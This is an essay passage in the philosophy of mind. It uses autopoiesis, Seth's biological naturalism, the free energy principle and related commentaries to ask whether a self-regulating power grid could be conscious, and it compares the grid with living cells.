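In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-production", to describe what living things have in common. As Seth explains it, an autopoietic system has a network of processes that continually makes the system's own material parts and maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory makes cars rather than itself, so it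 is not autopoietic.

In 1974, Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a simple computer model of the idea. Particles move around a board of squares. A catalyst joins them into links, which form a closed chain around the catalyst. The links sometimes decay and leave a gap, but the chain holds new links inside until one of them reaches the gap and closes it. The simulated cell therefore outlasts its individual links.

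The power grid regulates itself but doesn't make itself.

| | Living cell | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Makes and replaces its own proteins and fats | Factories make the parts, and crews install them |
| Boundary | Builds and repairs its own membrane | Builds no boundary |
| Fuel | Takes in food through channels it has made | People mine, pump and deliver most of the fuel |
| What it keeps steady | Acidity, salt levels and many other things | Mainly frequency and voltage |
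| After a shutdown | Usually falls apart within hours or days | Most equipment survives, and operators restart it |

The last row is close to what Aru and colleagues mean by saying that living things have "skin in the game". They apply the idea to language models, which lose nothing when someone switches them off. In an animal, cells die if they can't release energy from food, organs fail if enough of their cells die, and the animal dies if its organs fail. Cells also depend on organs, since brain cells start to die within minutes if the heart stops.

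In the grid, the dependence mostly runs in one direction. A worn bearing can stop a turbine, and losing the turbine can disturb the network. But a blackout doesn't make the bearings fall apart. After the blackout of 2003, operators restored most of the power within a few days because nearly all the equipment was still there. (This comparison is an inference, as is the rest of the application to the grid.)

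The contrast isn't perfect. Tardigrades, tiny animals, can dry out, almost stop their chemical activity and revive years later. People can also remain conscious while relying on others for much of their maintenance. A locked-in patient may need a machine to breathe and nurses to provide food through a tube, so outside help alone can't be what separates the patient from the grid. The patient's cells still rebuild themselves from the oxygen and food they receive, whereas workers have to install the copper wire delivered to a substation.

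### If the repair crews are part of the grid

One could argue that the grid does maintain itself if one counts people as part of it, as Blumsack does when he calls it an integrated human-technological system. This larger system repairs its own lines and obtains its own fuel. It can also make some of its own parts, because grid electricity runs steel mills and transformer factories.

Counting repair crews as part of the power grid would still not make it self-producing, because someone also has to make the transformers, mine the copper and grow the food that the workers eat. A system that included everyone it needed would be most of the economy, with the grid as one component. It would also have no clear boundary, since many transformers come from abroad. Varela later argued against applying autopoiesis to human institutions, and would presumably have resisted this use of it.

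Even if the economy maintains itself in the relevant sense, it doesn't follow that the economy is conscious. Self-maintenance was only one of the features that Schwitzgebel listed as shared by the United States and a rabbit. Counting the workers as parts of the grid therefore removes one reason for excluding it, but replaces the question of whether the grid is conscious with the harder question of whether nations are.

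### Why would life matter to experience?

A difference between cells and grids matters here only if it is relevant to experience. Seth tries to show that it is. His view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument starts with perception and works down to the cell.

1. The brain perceives the world by guessing what is causing its sensory signals. It compares the signals it predicts with the ones it receives, and uses the errors to improve the guess.
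2. It also makes predictions about the inside of the body, such as its blood pressure. Here the main aim is control. When you stand up, your blood pressure rises for a moment so that you don't faint.
3. The two kinds of prediction fit two kinds of experience. Visual experience presents objects in space, which suits a process for finding out what is there. Emotions feel good or bad, which suits a process for keeping the body in a safe condition.
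4. Regulation continues inside individual cells, including neurons. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, in which case the same spike both sends a signal and keeps the cell healthy.
5. If no clear line separates the brain's predictions from the self-maintenance of its cells, consciousness may depend on that self-maintenance.

To connect the top of this chain with the bottom, Seth uses the free energy principle, which is mainly the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing can survive in only a small share of the states that its matter could be in. It can't directly measure how unusual its state is, but it can keep down a quantity called variational free energy, $F$, which sets a limit:

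$$F \geq -\ln p(s)$$

Here $s$ stands for the signals the organism receives, and $p(s)$ for their probability under its own model of what to expect. The right-hand side is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 6.9 when it is one in a thousand. An organism that keeps $F$ low therefore rarely receives signals that are very unexpected for its kind, such as those a dangerously high body temperature would cause. Despite its name, $F$ is a statistical quantity, not the energy that drives a turbine.

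Under common assumptions about the errors, reducing $F$ amounts to reducing squared prediction errors, with more weight on reliable signals. The power grid's state estimator minimises a sum of the same form, so it is hard to use the mathematics to exclude the grid. The governors also act to return the frequency to a target, much as the body does with its temperature. Seth notes that robots could regulate themselves in this way without being autopoietic, and the grid seems to fit that description.

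Seth would answer that prediction in a living body is closely tied to metabolism. He suggests that the free energy in perception and the free energy in metabolism may be, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he says researchers still dispute this. In the grid, prediction is separate from physical upkeep. The wires don't decay when the state estimator is wrong, and the estimator doesn't use its predictions to rebuild the computer it runs on.

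The commentaries on Seth's article identify similar weaknesses. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The grid supports this criticism because it regulates itself and reduces prediction errors without being alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, also welcomes Seth's general approach but thinks its heavy reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. If he is right, a biological view doesn't need the features that are easiest to reproduce in a grid, and can focus on what living cells do differently.

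Seth separates a modest conclusion from a bold one. The modest conclusion is that we can understand human consciousness only by taking into account that we are living organisms. The link between emotion and regulation of the body gives this some support, but the modest conclusion has no implications for power grids. The bold conclusion is that consciousness depends on life, and only this would exclude the grid. The argument moves from the modest conclusion to the bold one in step 5, which a critic can reject while accepting the first four steps. By analogy, human eyesight might depend on living cells in every detail, but a camera could still record the same scene without any.

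### Living things that seem to feel nothing

Bacteria and plants also maintain themselves, and most people doubt that they have experiences. When a person is in dreamless sleep or under deep anaesthesia, her cells go on rebuilding themselves and her body still regulates its temperature and blood pressure to some extent, but she feels nothing. Being alive is therefore not enough for consciousness, unless bacteria feel something and each sleeper's cells have experiences that the sleeper knows nothing about.

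Seth describes the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives it a single, combined indication of how well it is doing in its surroundings. The bacterium uses this voltage to stay alive and maintains it through its metabolism. Lane thinks this could be a physical basis for feeling, even in bacteria, and that mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and release energy in our cells, help to produce consciousness in animals. The proposal would make feeling extremely widespread. The grid's frequency also gives a combined indication of how well supply is meeting demand, so a supporter of Lane's view would need to explain why the frequency isn't a feeling. The obvious answer is that the grid's parts don't depend on the frequency for their existence.

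Seth doesn't claim that life is sufficient for consciousness. He compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm, and leaves open what distinguishes conscious organisms from the rest. He tentatively suggests that consciousness involves combining many kinds of signals, from the body and its surroundings, to guide actions that matter for survival. Some living things may not need to do this.

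The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt have proposed a much fuller answer. They start with features of all living things, such as metabolism and a boundary, and add the reflexes of simple nervous systems. They think a conscious animal also needs special neurobiological features, including many types of neurons, elaborate sense organs such as image-forming eyes, layered pathways with signals running in both directions, brain maps of the body or the outside world, and mechanisms for attention and memory. On this basis, they attribute consciousness to all vertebrates, to arthropods such as insects and crabs, and to cephalopods such as octopuses, but not to plants or bacteria.

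The grid has rough counterparts to a few items on their list, including two-way influence and the network maps in its control rooms, but it lacks the living organisation that the list starts from. However, the list describes what conscious animals probably have in common, so it can't by itself show that anything without these features is unconscious.

### Is life necessary?

If consciousness requires life, the power grid isn't conscious, because it isn't alive. Bacteria are a counterexample to the claim that everything alive is conscious, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim. Its weakness is that no experiment has shown that life is necessary for consciousness.

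Seth's most direct evidence that consciousness depends on life is that every system known to be conscious is alive. He concludes that his view is no more speculative than the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. But these systems also all contain water, have neurons and evolved on Earth. Studying more animals won't show which of these properties matters, because they nearly always occur together.

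Ideally, researchers would remove life from a brain and leave everything else the same. The usual version of this thought experiment gradually replaces neurons with chips, but the person would say the same things whether or not her experience changed. Seth also doubts that anyone could do it. For example, neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. This makes a perfect electronic copy of a brain much less likely, but it doesn't show that such a copy would feel nothing if someone built it.

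Some evidence suggests that processes inside neurons matter for consciousness, as well as the connections between them. Aru and colleagues discuss large neurons in the cortex that receive signals about the outside world near the cell body, and signals from elsewhere in the brain at the far ends of their branches. Several anaesthetics disconnect the two ends, although the cells stay intact and can still fire. This is evidence about signalling within cells, which a sufficiently detailed computer model could include, so it isn't evidence that the cells have to maintain themselves. Aru and colleagues say they are not arguing that only living systems can be conscious.

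They compare consciousness with the chemical process by which cells release energy from food, which requires real molecules. Seth makes the same point with weather, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet inside the computer. If consciousness is like rain, the network of 145 million meters described in the previous section would only simulate a mind. But if it is more like arithmetic, simulating a mind would be enough to produce one, just as a computer simulating a calculator really does add. These comparisons don't establish whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic.

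A more promising approach is to find out how much the activity of neurons depends on the finer details of their biology. An engineer can predict how a generator will swing from its inertia and the power flowing through it, without knowing the crystal structure of its steel. Seth mentions methods for measuring whether a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted just as well without the small-scale details. If predicting a brain's behaviour required knowing about the metabolism of its cells, that would be a real difference between brains and grids, and it would make the bold version of Seth's view more plausible. However, a system's behaviour could depend on metabolism without its experience doing so.

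*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a detailed response by someone who had thought such views poorly motivated, calls Seth's case probably the most developed so far. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* is more sceptical. It cites hybrids of living and engineered material and surprising abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious system can be made of. That would prevent us from dismissing the grid because it is made of steel and copper, but it would not be a reason to think the grid is conscious.

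Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that supporters of biological views don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. The property is easier to name for the grid, which doesn't make or replace its own parts, but it is still unclear why this should matter. Seth's best answer is that feelings help an organism stay alive, so something with no life to protect has no use for them. But an ability can outlast the purpose it evolved for, and a system might also acquire it in some other way.

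Suppose the grid did make its own parts, with robots it powered mining the copper, building the transformers and replacing broken lines without human help. Seth doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, so he might have to count this grid as living in the relevant sense. It could also combine weather forecasts, sensor readings and stocks of spare parts to decide which repairs were most urgent for its survival. This comes close to his tentative description of what a conscious organism does. Many people would still doubt that the grid felt anything when a storm brought down its lines.
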